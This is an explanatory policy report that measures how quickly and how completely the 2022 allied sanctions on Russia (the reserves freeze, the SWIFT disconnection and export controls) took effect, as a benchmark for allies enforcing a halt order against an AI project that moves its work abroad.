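# The 2022 allied sanctions on Russia as a benchmark for stopping an AI project across borders

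## The 2022 sanctions and the AI question asked of them

The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and others began jointly imposing financial and trade sanctions on Russia in February 2022, when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. These sanctions are relevant to a question in AI governance: if one state ordered an AI project to stop and the project moved its work to another country, how quickly could that state's allies act together against the project, and how much would evade their restrictions?

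No group of governments has tried to stop an AI project across borders, so any evidence has to come from a similar case, and the 2022 sanctions are the natural candidate. Governments with quite different legal systems acted within days of one another against a single target that was working to evade the sanctions. They also left dated legal texts at almost every step, so readers can check how fast they acted without relying on ministers' accounts. The tools they used match those proposed for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development, which would be enforced at first through diplomacy, economic sanctions and export controls on AI chips.

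"How quickly" covers four intervals: from warning to plan, from trigger to agreement, from agreement to legal force, and from legal force to practical effect. Governments tend to hold press conferences when they reach agreement, but the target may feel very little until the sanctions take practical effect. "How completely" is less clear-cut. The coalition consists of the governments that together imposed sanctions on Russia from February 2022, chiefly the EU and the G7 group of large rich democracies, and it left some gaps on purpose and others by accident.

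### What the four instruments act on

A sanction is an order that a government gives to its own people, so it hurts the target only through people whom the coalition can command. Washington could not give orders to Russia's central bank, but it could order American banks to stop dealing with it. EU sanctions bind EU nationals anywhere in the world, companies incorporated under a member state's law, and any person or entity inside the EU, according to the Council of the EU's *How the EU adopts and reviews sanctions*. Everyone else can keep dealing with the target unless their own government joins in.

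The asset freeze applies to named people and companies. According to Bird & Bird's *EU and UK sanctions* (2025), the EU's version requires banks and others to freeze all funds and economic resources that a listed person owns, holds or controls, and bars anyone from making funds or resources available to that person, directly or indirectly. The listed person therefore cannot draw on an existing account or receive a salary into a new one. The freeze does not transfer ownership, so an oligarch whose villa is frozen still owns it.

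A ban on dealing with a central bank can cut a state off from its savings. Central banks hold reserves of foreign currency, securities and gold, which they can sell to support their own currency in a crisis. Much of this wealth exists only as entries in the books of foreign institutions, which answer to foreign governments. At the end of February 2022, the United States barred Americans from any transaction with Russia's central bank, finance ministry or National Wealth Fund. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia and Imposes Sanctions* (2022), this "effectively immobilizes" whatever the bank held in the United States or with Americans elsewhere. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) is worded a little more narrowly. It bans transactions related to managing the central bank's reserves and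 assets, including transactions with anyone acting on the bank's behalf.

This measure, the reserves freeze, stops Russia from using the money, though Russia still owns it. Both the American and EU versions included exemptions. The US Treasury licensed certain energy-related transactions on the same day, and the EU let national authorities approve a transaction that was strictly necessary for financial stability. In November 2026, OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, still listed the Russian central bank under the same directive.

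The SWIFT disconnection restricts communication. SWIFT is a Belgium-based network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, but it does not move the money itself. It had more than 11,000 member financial institutions in over 200 countries, according to Interfax's *Deadline for disconnection of sanctioned banks from SWIFT is March 12* (2022). A bank that loses access keeps its deposits and licence but loses the ordinary way of telling a foreign bank whom to pay. The operative article of the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) prohibits supplying "specialised financial messaging services" from 12 March 2022 to seven listed Russian banks and to any Russian entity more than half owned by one of them. It does not name SWIFT. One order to one kind of firm was enough to disconnect the banks because SWIFT is a control point, meaning a firm or office that the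 target must go through and that a coalition government can command.

Export controls act on both goods and know-how. The German research institute SWP explains that the American rules cover the re-export of goods already abroad and the transfer of sensitive know-how, data and blueprints. In rare cases they also cover goods made in foreign factories, if those goods are the "direct product" of American equipment. The United States had used this foreign direct product rule against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in August 2020, barring even chips with no American content if they were made with American tools. In 2022 it applied the rule to Russia. *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sets out a policy of denying every licence application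 for Russian military customers. Countries that adopted "substantially similar" controls were excluded from the rule, so their firms answered to their own governments instead of to Washington.

Export controls are also the hardest of these tools to enforce, because chips can be resold, while a central bank's account or a frozen villa stays where it is. SWP notes that American officials have limited means of checking where chips end up unless local authorities help them.

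### Who can give the order

In the United States, most of this rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Under the text in OFAC's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the country. The president may then block almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, so long as the person or the property falls under American jurisdiction. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" and report to it immediately, but Congress does not have to vote. People who wilfully break the rules risk up to twenty years in prison.

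The reserves freeze did not require a new emergency declaration, because the Treasury acted under an executive order on Russia that was already in force. The Commerce Department administers export controls separately, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA gives the president no power to impose tariffs, but the ruling did not limit sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) recounts that the Court contrasted tariffs with the law's other powers, which it took to cover steps a president might take "in sanctioning foreign actors". A president who wanted to repeat the 2022 measures today could still use the same statute.

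The EU needs two legal acts to impose asset freezes and other economic sanctions. The first is a decision, proposed by the High Representative, who is in effect the EU's foreign minister. Working groups and then the member states' ambassadors review it, and the Council, where the governments sit, must adopt it unanimously, so any one of the 27 can block it. The second is a regulation, which the High Representative and the European Commission propose jointly and which binds everyone in the EU directly, without 27 national laws. The Council usually adopts both texts together and they take effect the same day, as happened with the reserves freeze on 28 February 2022. It helped that the reserves freeze and the SWIFT disconnection were both amendments to a 2014 regulation on Russia. The Council leaves enforcement, the weakest part of the system, primarily to the member states.

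British ministers have the shortest route to imposing sanctions. Under the *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018*, a Secretary of State or the Treasury can make sanctions regulations. Regulations outside the United Nations framework generally take effect immediately, and Parliament votes on them afterwards. The Act's official glossary calls this the "made-affirmative procedure". The regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within 28 days, but long adjournments do not count towards that limit, and anything already done under the regulations remains valid.

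None of the three systems required a legislature to vote before the order took effect. The president reports to Congress, British ministers have four weeks to win a vote in Parliament, and the Council informs the European Parliament. Allied governments can therefore impose sanctions as fast as their executives can act, at least where the threat is foreign and the legal powers already exist. A halt order that needed a new statute in each country would have to wait for each legislature to vote.

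### Who joined and who stayed out

The size of the coalition depends on what is counted. The firmest number comes from the foreign direct product rule, because the American government had to publish a list of the countries it was exempting from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* (2022) lists 32 partners on 3 March 2022: the 27 EU members plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. South Korea was added a week later. The total reached 37 in April with the four countries named in the U.S. Commerce Department's *Commerce Announces Addition of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, and Switzerland to Global Export Controls Coalition*. Taiwan was added in February 2023, which makes 39 including the United States.

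Looser definitions of the coalition produce higher counts. The compliance firm Castellum.AI, in *What Are Countries Doing to Counter Russia’s War?*, named 45 countries, including Ukraine, that had imposed sanctions or pledged to. The International Working Group on Russian Sanctions' *Export Controls* (2024) gives a figure of more than 50. Researchers at the European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) counted Singapore among the countries that had imposed sanctions by early March 2022, but it is missing from the American list. They also recorded that Switzerland broke with its long-standing neutrality on 28 February to mirror the EU's financial sanctions. According to SWP, the breadth of the coalition surprised both Moscow and Washington, which is some reason to treat 2022 as a better than average case of allied coordination.

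SWP also observes that the members were largely high-income countries. Together they made up about 58 per cent of world GDP, by the International Working Group's reckoning. China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates all stayed out, for reasons that differ a good deal:

- China leaned toward Russia while keeping some distance from its troubles, in a classification by the Economist's forecasting unit that the Wilson Center reports.
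- India relied on Russia for energy and arms, and NE Global's *As the global sanctions net tightens, weak spots emerge* adds that it wanted Russian support against China.
- Turkey voted for the United Nations resolution on the invasion and criticised the sanctions anyway.
- The Emirates abstained in the Security Council, and the Washington Examiner's *Which countries have decided not to sanction Russia?* put the caution of the Gulf states down to business ties.

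In a working paper for the Kiel Institute, a German economics institute, Chowdhry and co-authors estimate that adding China to the coalition would have raised Russia's welfare loss by 22 per cent. That estimate covers the whole economy, and an absent country can matter far more for a short list of specialised goods, since it only has to sell them or pass them on. The International Working Group found that Russia's imports of the items its weapons makers need most came mainly through China, Turkey and the Emirates.

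China did not join the 2022 sanctions, but it and the United States would jointly lead the AI treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. The sanctions record covers only what rich allies managed without China, so it cannot show what the two powers could do together.

### The AI side of the comparison

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, hundreds of billions or more in a large system. They are stored as a file, which anyone who has it can copy. Training is the automated computation that sets these numbers. AI chips are the specialised processors that do this computation, and building a leading model takes thousands of them. A halt order is a government's legal instruction to stop training or running an AI system.

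Halt orders could be broad or narrow. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetical operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Existing models could keep running. A government frightened by one particular system might well want to order that system switched off while letting other training continue.

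The clearest difference between the two cases is where the target keeps its property. Russia is a state beyond the reach of any coalition court, but it had left a great deal of money in coalition countries. An AI project is usually a company with its offices, bank accounts and staff in the country that wants to stop it. That country's government can use ordinary law and police against the project, and needs allies only to deal with whatever moves abroad.

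That difference also affects the legal tools. IEEPA requires a threat with a substantial foreign source and property with some foreign interest in it, so it fits a project that has gone abroad better than an American company working in America. It also has an exemption that hardly mattered in Russia's case. The president may not use it to block the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format, which arguably includes a file of weights. The exemption doesn't cover material already under certain export controls, so putting weights under those controls beforehand would help the American government use IEEPA to stop them from being sent abroad.

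## Freezing the central bank's reserves: how fast it was

Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022, and by the following Monday its central bank had lost the use of a little under half of its reserves. Four days is therefore a fair answer to the question of how fast the coalition moved, at least for the United States, the EU and Canada. But it leaves out the months of work before the invasion, and it lumps together political agreement and legal drafting, which can move at very different speeds. The four intervals keep these apart:

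- Warning to plan runs from the first good evidence of a coming crisis to the point where governments have a measure that they could order.
- Trigger to agreement runs from the crisis itself to a joint commitment to a specific measure.
- Agreement to legal force ends when breaking the ban becomes unlawful.
- Legal force to practical effect ends when the target can no longer do what the ban forbids. For the reserves freeze, that is the moment when banks start turning down Moscow's orders.

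### The months before the invasion

American officials began designing sanctions in October 2021, as classified intelligence showed Russian forces building up around Ukraine, according to Mattingly's *Inside the months of work that allowed the US and its allies* (CNN). The Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022) puts the start in November, when President Biden asked his Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, to draw up options. Both dates may be right, since a small team could have started before the president formally asked.

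By mid-November, officials from the White House and three departments were trying to recruit allies, some of whom doubted the American intelligence at first. A State Department official told the Financial Times that top administration officials then spent 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls with the EU and its member states until the invasion. That adds up to roughly 150 to 200 hours. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had her chief of staff run the EU's side from her office because she wanted to avoid a repeat of the Belarus sanctions package, which member states had recently weakened by winning exceptions for their own industries.

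A small American team toured Britain, France, Belgium and Germany in the first week of February to settle the last details. *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine* (Boak, 2022), an Associated Press report, describes February meetings that often lasted six hours, with the Europeans reluctant to ban some of the exports on the American list. It took between three and four months to get from the warning to a plan for the sanctions package as a whole. Whether that package included the reserves freeze is disputed.

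### From invasion to joint announcement

On 22 February, two days before the invasion, Ukraine's culture minister, Oleksandr Tkachenko, urged Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, to get the reserves frozen before Russia could move them, according to the Reuters reporters Scherer and Nickel. She started calling her American counterparts the same day. On 24 February, a few hours after Russian tanks crossed the border, she sent the US Treasury and the State Department a written proposal for how to freeze them, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau raised the idea at an emergency summit of G7 leaders.

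That night the EU's leaders held their own summit, where the Italian prime minister, Mario Draghi, argued for freezing the reserves. An EU official told the Financial Times that Draghi had said Russia could use them to soften every other sanction, for example by supporting the rouble and propping up banks that had lost access to foreign markets.

Daleep Singh, Biden's deputy national security adviser for international economics, was the main advocate of the freeze in Washington. Edward Fishman, a scholar of economic warfare at Columbia University, writes in *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025) that Singh's European counterparts told him they would follow if the White House was ready to act. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen was harder to persuade. Other countries hold reserves in dollars partly because they expect to be able to spend them in an emergency. If they saw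 Russia lose that ability overnight, they might move their reserves out of dollars, which would make it more expensive for the United States to borrow and run large deficits. Yellen didn't want to risk that to punish Putin.

By Saturday 26 February a deal was close. Von der Leyen spent the day on the phone in Brussels while Yellen checked the details, and the Europeans grew anxious that Moscow would hear of the plan. Von der Leyen asked Draghi to talk to Yellen directly. The two knew each other well from his time heading the European Central Bank and hers chairing the US Federal Reserve. They had settled it by the evening. Fishman presents Draghi's call as changing Yellen's mind, whereas in the Financial Times account she seems to have been checking details as much as objecting. Either way, one official's doubts held up the coalition for most of a day, and a personal relationship helped to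 resolve them.

The United States, the European Commission, France, Germany, Italy, Britain and Canada published a joint statement that evening. They committed to stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves "in ways that undermine the impact of our sanctions" (quoted by the news service MNI) and announced that selected banks would be disconnected from SWIFT. Japan, the remaining G7 member, signed later. Its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, said on Monday that Japan would take part (Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, *Press Conference by the Prime Minister regarding His Telephone Talk*, 2022).

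Trigger to agreement therefore took a little under three days.

### From announcement to law

The joint statement was not binding, so each government still had to issue its own ban, and the bans differed in timing and form.

| Jurisdiction | When the ban took effect | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 28 February, on issue | Any transaction with the central bank by an American person or firm |
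| EU | 28 February, on publication | Transactions related to managing the bank's reserves and assets |
| Canada | 28 February, on registration | Nearly all dealings with the bank |
| Japan | Decision on 28 February, freeze announced on 1 March | The bank's assets in Japan |
| United Kingdom | 1 March, 5pm | Financial services for managing the bank's reserves and assets |
| Switzerland | 4 March, 6pm | Transactions with the bank |

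The American directive on Russia's central bank was unusual in allowing no time to comply. The Federal Register (2022) prints it alongside three other Russia directives from the same week. One of these, issued on 24 February, cut off Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, from accounts at American banks, but gave those banks until 26 March to comply. Another, on new debt and shares, allowed the same period.

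Canada's cabinet also saved time by adding Russia's central bank, finance ministry and National Wealth Fund to an existing list of sanctioned persons, which took three lines. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2022) applied the ban from the day of registration, before the government had printed it in the official gazette.

Britain's ban took effect later than its announcement suggested. The Financial Times describes a frantic weekend at the Treasury as officials tried to finish the details before London's markets opened at 7am on Monday. But the UK government's *UK Statement on Further Economic Sanctions Targeted at the Central Bank*, published that Monday, announces only an "intention" to ban dealings. The ban itself is in *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 5) Regulations 2022*. A minister signed the regulations at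 11.30am on Tuesday and laid them before Parliament at 4pm, and they came into force at 5pm, 34 hours after the markets had opened. Until then, British law did not stop a London bank from carrying out a Russian order, although few banks would have wanted to do so after the Chancellor and the Governor of the Bank of England had jointly announced the ban.

The British rules were also narrower than the announcement. Ministers had spoken of banning financial transactions involving the central bank. The regulations ban only financial services for reserve management, and only where the firm knows or has reasonable cause to suspect who the customer is. The Treasury can license exceptions on several grounds, including "to deal with an extraordinary situation".

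Switzerland's government decided on 28 February to adopt the EU's first two packages, but the ban on central bank transactions did not take effect until the evening of Friday 4 March, according to SECO's *Ukraine* (2022), a notice from the Swiss economics ministry. Under Swiss law, Russia's central bank could deal with Swiss institutions for four more days.

Some accounts date the European freeze earlier. A Reuters chronology carried by Rappler attributes it to a package that EU experts finished at around 11.30pm on Friday 25 February. That appears to be a mistake. A table in *Sanctions Package III of 28 February*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, lists the central bank ban under Monday's measures. FStech's *UK announces sanctions against Russia's central bank* quotes von der Leyen still saying on Sunday that the EU "will also ban" the bank's transactions. The U.S. Department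 of the Treasury wrote on Monday that the EU had acted "last night", probably because of the time difference, since midnight in Brussels is early evening in Washington.

So agreement to legal force took about two days in the three fastest jurisdictions, three in Britain and six in Switzerland.

### How much preparation the freeze needed

Participants give different accounts of how ready the coalition was. According to American officials, the plan was ready before the invasion. Two senior officials told Boak that they kept the option from the allies until the invasion had begun, because Russia might have moved its money if word had got out. Officials in Washington similarly told Reuters that they had put in "months of work on the measure".

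Fishman, by contrast, writes that freezing the reserves was such an extreme option that no officials on either side of the Atlantic had ever vetted it thoroughly. According to the Financial Times, planners had spent more of their time before the war on which Russian banks to cut off from SWIFT. Mattingly reported that same weekend that officials were still discussing the scale of the central bank sanctions after announcing them.

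The anonymous officials had some reason to make a success look planned, just as the Canadian sources had some reason to stress Freeland's part in it. The legal texts from the days before the freeze offer a partial check. On 22 February, the United States only tightened its restrictions on trading Russian government and central bank bonds. On 23 February, the EU banned financing for the Russian government and the central bank, according to the policy database Global Trade Alert. On 24 February, the day Freeland sent her proposal to Washington, Canada's new regulations covered only dealings in the central bank's new debt, according to Mondaq's *Update on Canadian Sanctions and Other Economic Measures Against Russia*. These measures made it harder for the central bank to borrow but did not affect the money it already had. They don't rule out an earlier plan to freeze the reserves, because a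 government hiding such a plan would also have published mild rules.

Yellen's objection is better evidence. A thorough review would have settled early on whether a freeze would damage the dollar, but that question was still open on the Saturday. Most likely, a few people in Washington had worked on the idea for some time and kept it to themselves, but nobody with the authority to approve it had decided to use it. The officials' stated reason for secrecy would also explain why the Europeans hadn't studied it.

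If that is right, the freeze itself needed very little preparation. The American prohibition is one sentence long, and the EU's is three short paragraphs. Both built on Russia sanctions already in force, as did Britain's, which amended regulations from 2019. The coalition did need these existing laws, along with officials who had spent months learning what each other's governments could and could not do. With both in place, it took four days to agree on one more measure. A group of governments without them would probably need longer.

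The haste caused problems, mostly in the exceptions. The law firm Simmons & Simmons complained in *Financial sanctions against Russia, following the invasion of Ukraine* that the British government had drafted the licences accompanying its financial measures quickly and that in some cases it showed, with effects that were not entirely clear. The US Treasury said it would follow its energy licence with further authorisations and guidance as needed. A blunt ban with details added later is tolerable when the main aim is to stop money from leaving.

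### What happens at the custodian

Investment banks outside Russia held most of the reserves as custodians, meaning they looked after securities as agents for the Russian central bank, according to *Reserves freeze sends shivers through Moscow* by OMFIF, a research group that studies central banks. Most of the frozen money was at one custodian, the Belgian clearing house Euroclear, according to NV's *U.S. prods G7 to seize Russian assets*.

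Suppose Russia's central bank holds a French government bond through Euroclear and wants to sell it. The bank instructs Euroclear to move the bond to the buyer's account in exchange for the buyer's euros. To spend those euros or swap them for another currency, the bank needs another institution to carry out a second instruction. Under the EU's ban, any European firm that carries out either instruction breaks the law. The bond therefore stays on Russia's account without any official having to find or remove it, and if it matures, the repayment stays at Euroclear too.

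Central banks also hold assets for one another. The Bank of Japan planned to freeze the yen assets it held for Russia so that Russia couldn't move them home or to other institutions, according to a Nikkei report in The Japan Times (2022). The sums in Japan came to tens of billions of dollars. Reuters, in the Malay Mail (2022), reported the government's announcement of the freeze the next day.

The freeze took practical effect almost as soon as it had legal force, because a few large, heavily regulated institutions kept the central bank's accounts and could refuse its instructions once they knew of the ban, and because Russia had no other way to reach the assets.

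A government may not know what its own banks hold. Canada's NDP, an opposition party, says that at least C$22 billion of the Russian central bank's money is in Canada but that Canadian law does not freeze it. The money appears to be held in Canadian banks through Euroclear, a Belgian firm subject to EU law, so only the EU's sanctions cover it. The party wants Euroclear to say which banks hold the money, so that Canada can apply its own freeze in case the EU's lapses. In June 2026 the European Resilience Initiative Center's *Identifying and independently freezing Russian state assets held within Canadian jurisdiction* (2026) was still asking the Canadian government to do this. Canada was among the first to ban dealings with the central bank, but if the campaigners are right, it still had not frozen this money more than four years later.

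The freeze also affected Russia's wider economy quickly, but that effect was less lasting. On the Monday of the freeze, the central bank more than doubled its main interest rate and imposed capital controls as the rouble collapsed. RMA's *Japan Imposes Sanctions on Russia and Belarus* (2022) quotes the bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, as saying that conditions had "altered dramatically" and that the banking sector was short of liquidity. The rouble fell from 87 to the dollar on the day of the invasion to 102 a week later. Within about five weeks it had regained much of the loss, although the reserves were still frozen. The freeze did what the law required from the first day, but that alone didn't cripple the Russian economy.

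### Why surprise mattered

An owner who expects a freeze can sell the assets or move them to a custodian in a country that won't take part. Russia started selling reserves on 24 February to support the rouble, according to *Banks are stopping Putin from tapping a $630 billion war chest* (Gordon, 2022). In *US and allies bar Russian Central Bank from accessing reserves worldwide* (Kolinovsky and Gomez, 2022), an American official said the ban took effect at once because allies had told Washington over the weekend that Russia's central bank was trying to move assets and that a great deal would start to move on Monday morning.

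The allies benefited from announcing their plan on a Saturday evening, because the major markets were shut until Monday and Russia could do little with the notice. The same two days between agreement and law would have been far more dangerous midweek. An EU official told the Financial Times that the measures had to be ready by the time markets opened so that banks would not process any trades. Britain had not put its measures into law by then, and it is hard to say how much its announcement alone achieved.

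Still, the importance of surprise may be overstated. Biden had been threatening for months to impose the most severe sanctions ever, yet Russia had left about half of its reserves where the coalition could reach them, partly because it had few other places to put them. Gordon notes that China was the only major issuer of a reserve currency that had not joined the freeze. Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo told the Financial Times that the Americans knew Russia could not find another convertible currency to move its reserves into. With a week's notice, Russia could probably have saved some of the money by buying yuan or gold, but moving some $300 billion that way would have been difficult.

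Russia also seems to have prepared for a freeze by the United States rather than by Europe. Its central bank had swapped most of its dollars for euros and gold in the years before the invasion, and OMFIF puts the share of reserves left in dollars at 7 per cent, which would be about $44 billion. An American freeze of only those dollars would have been a nuisance. The measure was so large because the Europeans, whom Putin expected to hold back, took part.

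Fishman argues that by keeping the freeze secret, the allies also gave up their best chance of deterring the invasion, because Putin could not be frightened by a sanction he never saw coming. He thinks that committing to it in advance might have given them a much better chance of stopping the war. But a credible public threat would also have prompted Russia to move its money, and the more it moved, the weaker the threat would have become. By the time of the invasion, deterrence had failed, so only the case for surprise remained.

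### How much of the reserves the freeze caught

Estimates of Russia's total reserves at the time range from about $630 billion to the Financial Times's $643 billion. The firmest figure for the amount frozen is close to US$280 billion, which Freeland gave in Government of Canada's *Statement by the Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Finance* (2024). Many other accounts round it to $300 billion. By these figures, the freeze covered between 44 and 48 per cent of the reserves, slightly less than the usual estimate of "about half".

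OMFIF's early estimate of the frozen share was around two-thirds. Its breakdown suggests that it subtracted gold (a little over 21 per cent of the reserves) and the reserves held in China (around 14 per cent), which leaves about 65 per cent. That would be right if the coalition could have frozen everything held outside Russia and China. The estimate exceeds the eventual figure by more than $100 billion. Russia may have kept some of that money in other countries that didn't join the sanctions, and it spent some between the invasion and the freeze, but the published totals do not show how much of the gap each explains.

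The coalition could not freeze Russia's gold or its yuan assets. The gold was in the central bank's own vaults, so there was no foreign custodian to order to freeze it. But OMFIF thought that to sell it, Russia would need a friendly central bank willing to take the political risk, and that China's was probably the only candidate. The yuan assets, which Gordon puts at 13 per cent of the reserves or roughly $80 billion, did depend on foreign institutions, but these answered to Beijing. China's banking regulator said on 2 March that it would not participate in sanctions.

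The coalition froze the reserves Russia had already saved but exempted energy payments, so Russia could keep earning more. OMFIF estimated that Russia's oil and gas sales were bringing in about $20 billion a month, enough to match the frozen amount in 14 or 15 months. By Fishman's figures, Russia made $220 billion from oil exports in 2022 alone. American officials said openly that they were sparing energy to protect the global recovery and to avoid a jump in prices, which would have benefited Putin as a major exporter. The later arguments over whether to spend the frozen money on Ukraine concerned only Russia's savings and did not address this income.

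## Disconnecting Russian banks from SWIFT

In their joint statement of 26 February 2022, the allies promised to cut selected Russian banks off from SWIFT as well as to freeze reserves. The freeze became law within two days, but the SWIFT disconnection took two weeks, even though planners had spent more of the pre-war months on it than on the freeze. Most of those two weeks passed because the EU chose to give the network and its users ten days' notice.

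### What happens when a bank sends a message

Suppose a German company wants to pay a Russian supplier that banks with VTB, Russia's second-largest bank. The company's bank in Frankfurt sends VTB a SWIFT message giving the amount, the currency, the accounts and a standard code for each bank. The money moves separately. If the two banks hold accounts with each other, which makes them correspondent banks, the Frankfurt bank can credit VTB's account on its own books. Otherwise they need a settlement system such as TARGET2, which the euro area's central banks ran at the time for payments between banks.

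Banks sent payment instructions by telex until SWIFT, founded in 1973, replaced it. By 2021 the network carried an average of 42 million messages a day, according to *Russia's war on Ukraine* (Stamegna and Boehm, 2022).

Because SWIFT carries only the payment instructions, a disconnected bank can still be paid if it finds another way to send them. For this reason, *Russia's ban from SWIFT* argues that the real "nuclear option" would be to forbid Western correspondent banks from handling any transactions for Russian banks. The Frankfurt bank then could not credit VTB, however the instruction arrived. The EU did not extend such a ban to every disconnected bank until July 2025.

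### Why one regulation was enough

SWIFT has about 2,400 shareholders around the world. The central banks of the G-10, a group of rich economies, oversee it, and a wider forum set up in 2012 added other central banks, including Russia's and China's. But SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, so it must follow EU regulations. It says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and cannot choose which country's sanctions to follow.

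Because SWIFT was a control point for international payments, the EU's ban also affected payments between countries that had imposed no sanctions. An Indian bank was still free under Indian law to pay VTB, but it could no longer send the instruction over SWIFT.

The EU had already prohibited SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks in March 2012. SWIFT reconnected many of them after the EU took them off its sanctions list in January 2016. In November 2018 SWIFT again suspended certain Iranian banks, citing the stability of the wider financial system rather than an EU regulation. The United States restored its sanctions on Iran the same month, which suggests that a firm like SWIFT may also respond to pressure from a government that has no formal power to command it.

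The ban was narrower than "cut off from SWIFT" implies. Russian banks broke no EU rule by finding a substitute. The European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023) confirms that Europeans could still do permitted trade through a disconnected bank by paper, fax or email, as long as the bank was not also under an asset freeze. The ban also left out subsidiaries incorporated outside Russia, so a listed bank's subsidiary in Kazakhstan could stay on the network, though a branch there could not.

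### From 24 February to 12 March

In September 2021, before the war, the European Parliament asked the EU to consider cutting Russia off from SWIFT. The coalition left this out of the sanctions it announced on the day of the invasion, partly to placate European governments whose countries used SWIFT to pay for Russian fuel, as Mattingly reported. Biden said that day that it was "always an option" but not one the rest of Europe wanted to take. Two days later the allies agreed to it. A Reuters report carried by Rappler (2022) describes American and British pressure for the ban and some persuading of eurozone countries.

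The joint statement did not name any banks, so the EU still had to choose them. Its member states' ambassadors agreed on seven on 1 March. The Council adopted the regulation the same day and published it on 2 March. The ban took legal effect on 12 March, 16 days after the invasion, and SWIFT disconnected all seven banks that day. The allies had agreed on the measure less than three days after the invasion, as they had with the reserves freeze, but the ban took another 14 days to gain legal force. The EU spent four of those days choosing the banks and publishing the regulation, and the other ten were a notice period.

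The notice period was officially meant to give SWIFT and others time to implement the measure and to soften the effect on European businesses and markets, according to the European Commission's *Ukraine: EU agrees to exclude key Russian banks from SWIFT* (2022). Its length was negotiated. Bloomberg's *EU to Ban Seven Russian Banks From SWIFT, Spare Key Firms* (2022) reported that one major member state had asked for 30 days.

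SWIFT probably didn't need the ten days for the technical work. The next two rounds each took 11 days, although SWIFT had already done the job twice by June. Swift (2022) reports that the EU adopted a ban on three Belarusian banks on 9 March and SWIFT disconnected them on 20 March, and that a further regulation appeared on 3 June and SWIFT carried it out on 14 June. More likely, the time was mainly for banks and their customers to finish payments already under way or reroute them.

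How a bank could use its ten days' notice depended on which other sanctions it faced. White & Case's *EU de-SWIFTs seven Russian banks; prohibits investments with RDIF* (2022) lists these in a table. The United States had already put all seven banks on its main blocking list, and Britain had frozen the assets of all but Novikombank. The EU had frozen the assets of only VEB, Bank Rossiya and Promsvyazbank, so the notice was of little use to those three in Europe. The other four, VTB, Bank Otkritie, Novikombank and Sovcombank, could keep using SWIFT for ordinary payments with European banks until 12 March. Before then, they could collect money they were owed and settle their customers' bills, and customers could open accounts elsewhere.

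The law firm's text describes stricter sanctions than its table does. According to the text, the combined sanctions barred any EU entity from dealing with any of the seven banks. That was not true of four of the banks, whose assets the EU had not frozen.

Advance notice of the SWIFT cutoff hurt the coalition much less than advance notice of the reserve freeze would have, because a commercial bank can't move its SWIFT connection to a friendlier country and can only prepare to operate without it.

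### The two banks left out

The coalition deliberately exempted Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, its third-largest, from the SWIFT ban. The two banks handled most of the payments for Russian oil and gas, and the EU got about 40 per cent of its gas from Russia.

The EU's first list left a very large gap. The two banks it omitted held assets of about 45 trillion roubles, according to the 2021 figures in *These are the 7 Russian banks banned from SWIFT* (Liboreiro, 2022), while VTB, by far the largest bank on the list, held 18.6 trillion. A senior EU official told Liboreiro that the listed banks, excluding the development bank VEB, made up just 25 per cent of the Russian banking system. The list fell far short of cutting off every Russian institution, which Alexei Kudrin, a former Russian finance minister, had suggested could shrink the economy by 5 per cent, according to DLA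 Piper's *Explaining SWIFT and recent actions*.

The EU could protect energy payments only by leaving whole banks off the list, because SWIFT doesn't control what its users' messages are for. The EU could order it to drop a bank, but not to drop every payment except those for gas. The banks left off the list could then send messages about everything else as well. The messaging ban has no exemptions, and the Commission refused one even for margin calls, which are demands for more collateral on an open trade. The American ban on dealing with Russia's central bank could exempt energy alone because it applied to transactions.

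One official also gave reporters another explanation, that the EU had picked banks for their connection to the Russian state and had "not gone for a blanket ban" (Daily Sabah, *Europe cuts 7 Russian banks off SWIFT system*). That can't explain why Sberbank was left off the list, since it is majority-owned by the Russian state. Liboreiro's report of the negotiations is more convincing: over half of the member states wanted both banks on the list, but the decision had to be unanimous and some governments objected.

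Niclas Poitiers, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the result "a half-hearted measure" and pointed out that Russian firms could move their accounts to an unlisted bank. Doing so was lawful because unlisted banks were exempt. However, the Council of the EU had banned anyone from knowingly helping to evade the measure, for instance by acting as a stand-in for a listed bank. The EU can close an exemption by adding a bank's name to an annex, if its members agree, but it has to detect evasion before it can stop it.

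### How the list grew

The EU ended most of the exemption in June 2022 by adding Sberbank, Credit Bank of Moscow and Russian Agricultural Bank to the list of banks cut off from SWIFT. Gazprombank stayed connected. SWIFT disconnected no more Russian banks under sanctions until March 2025.

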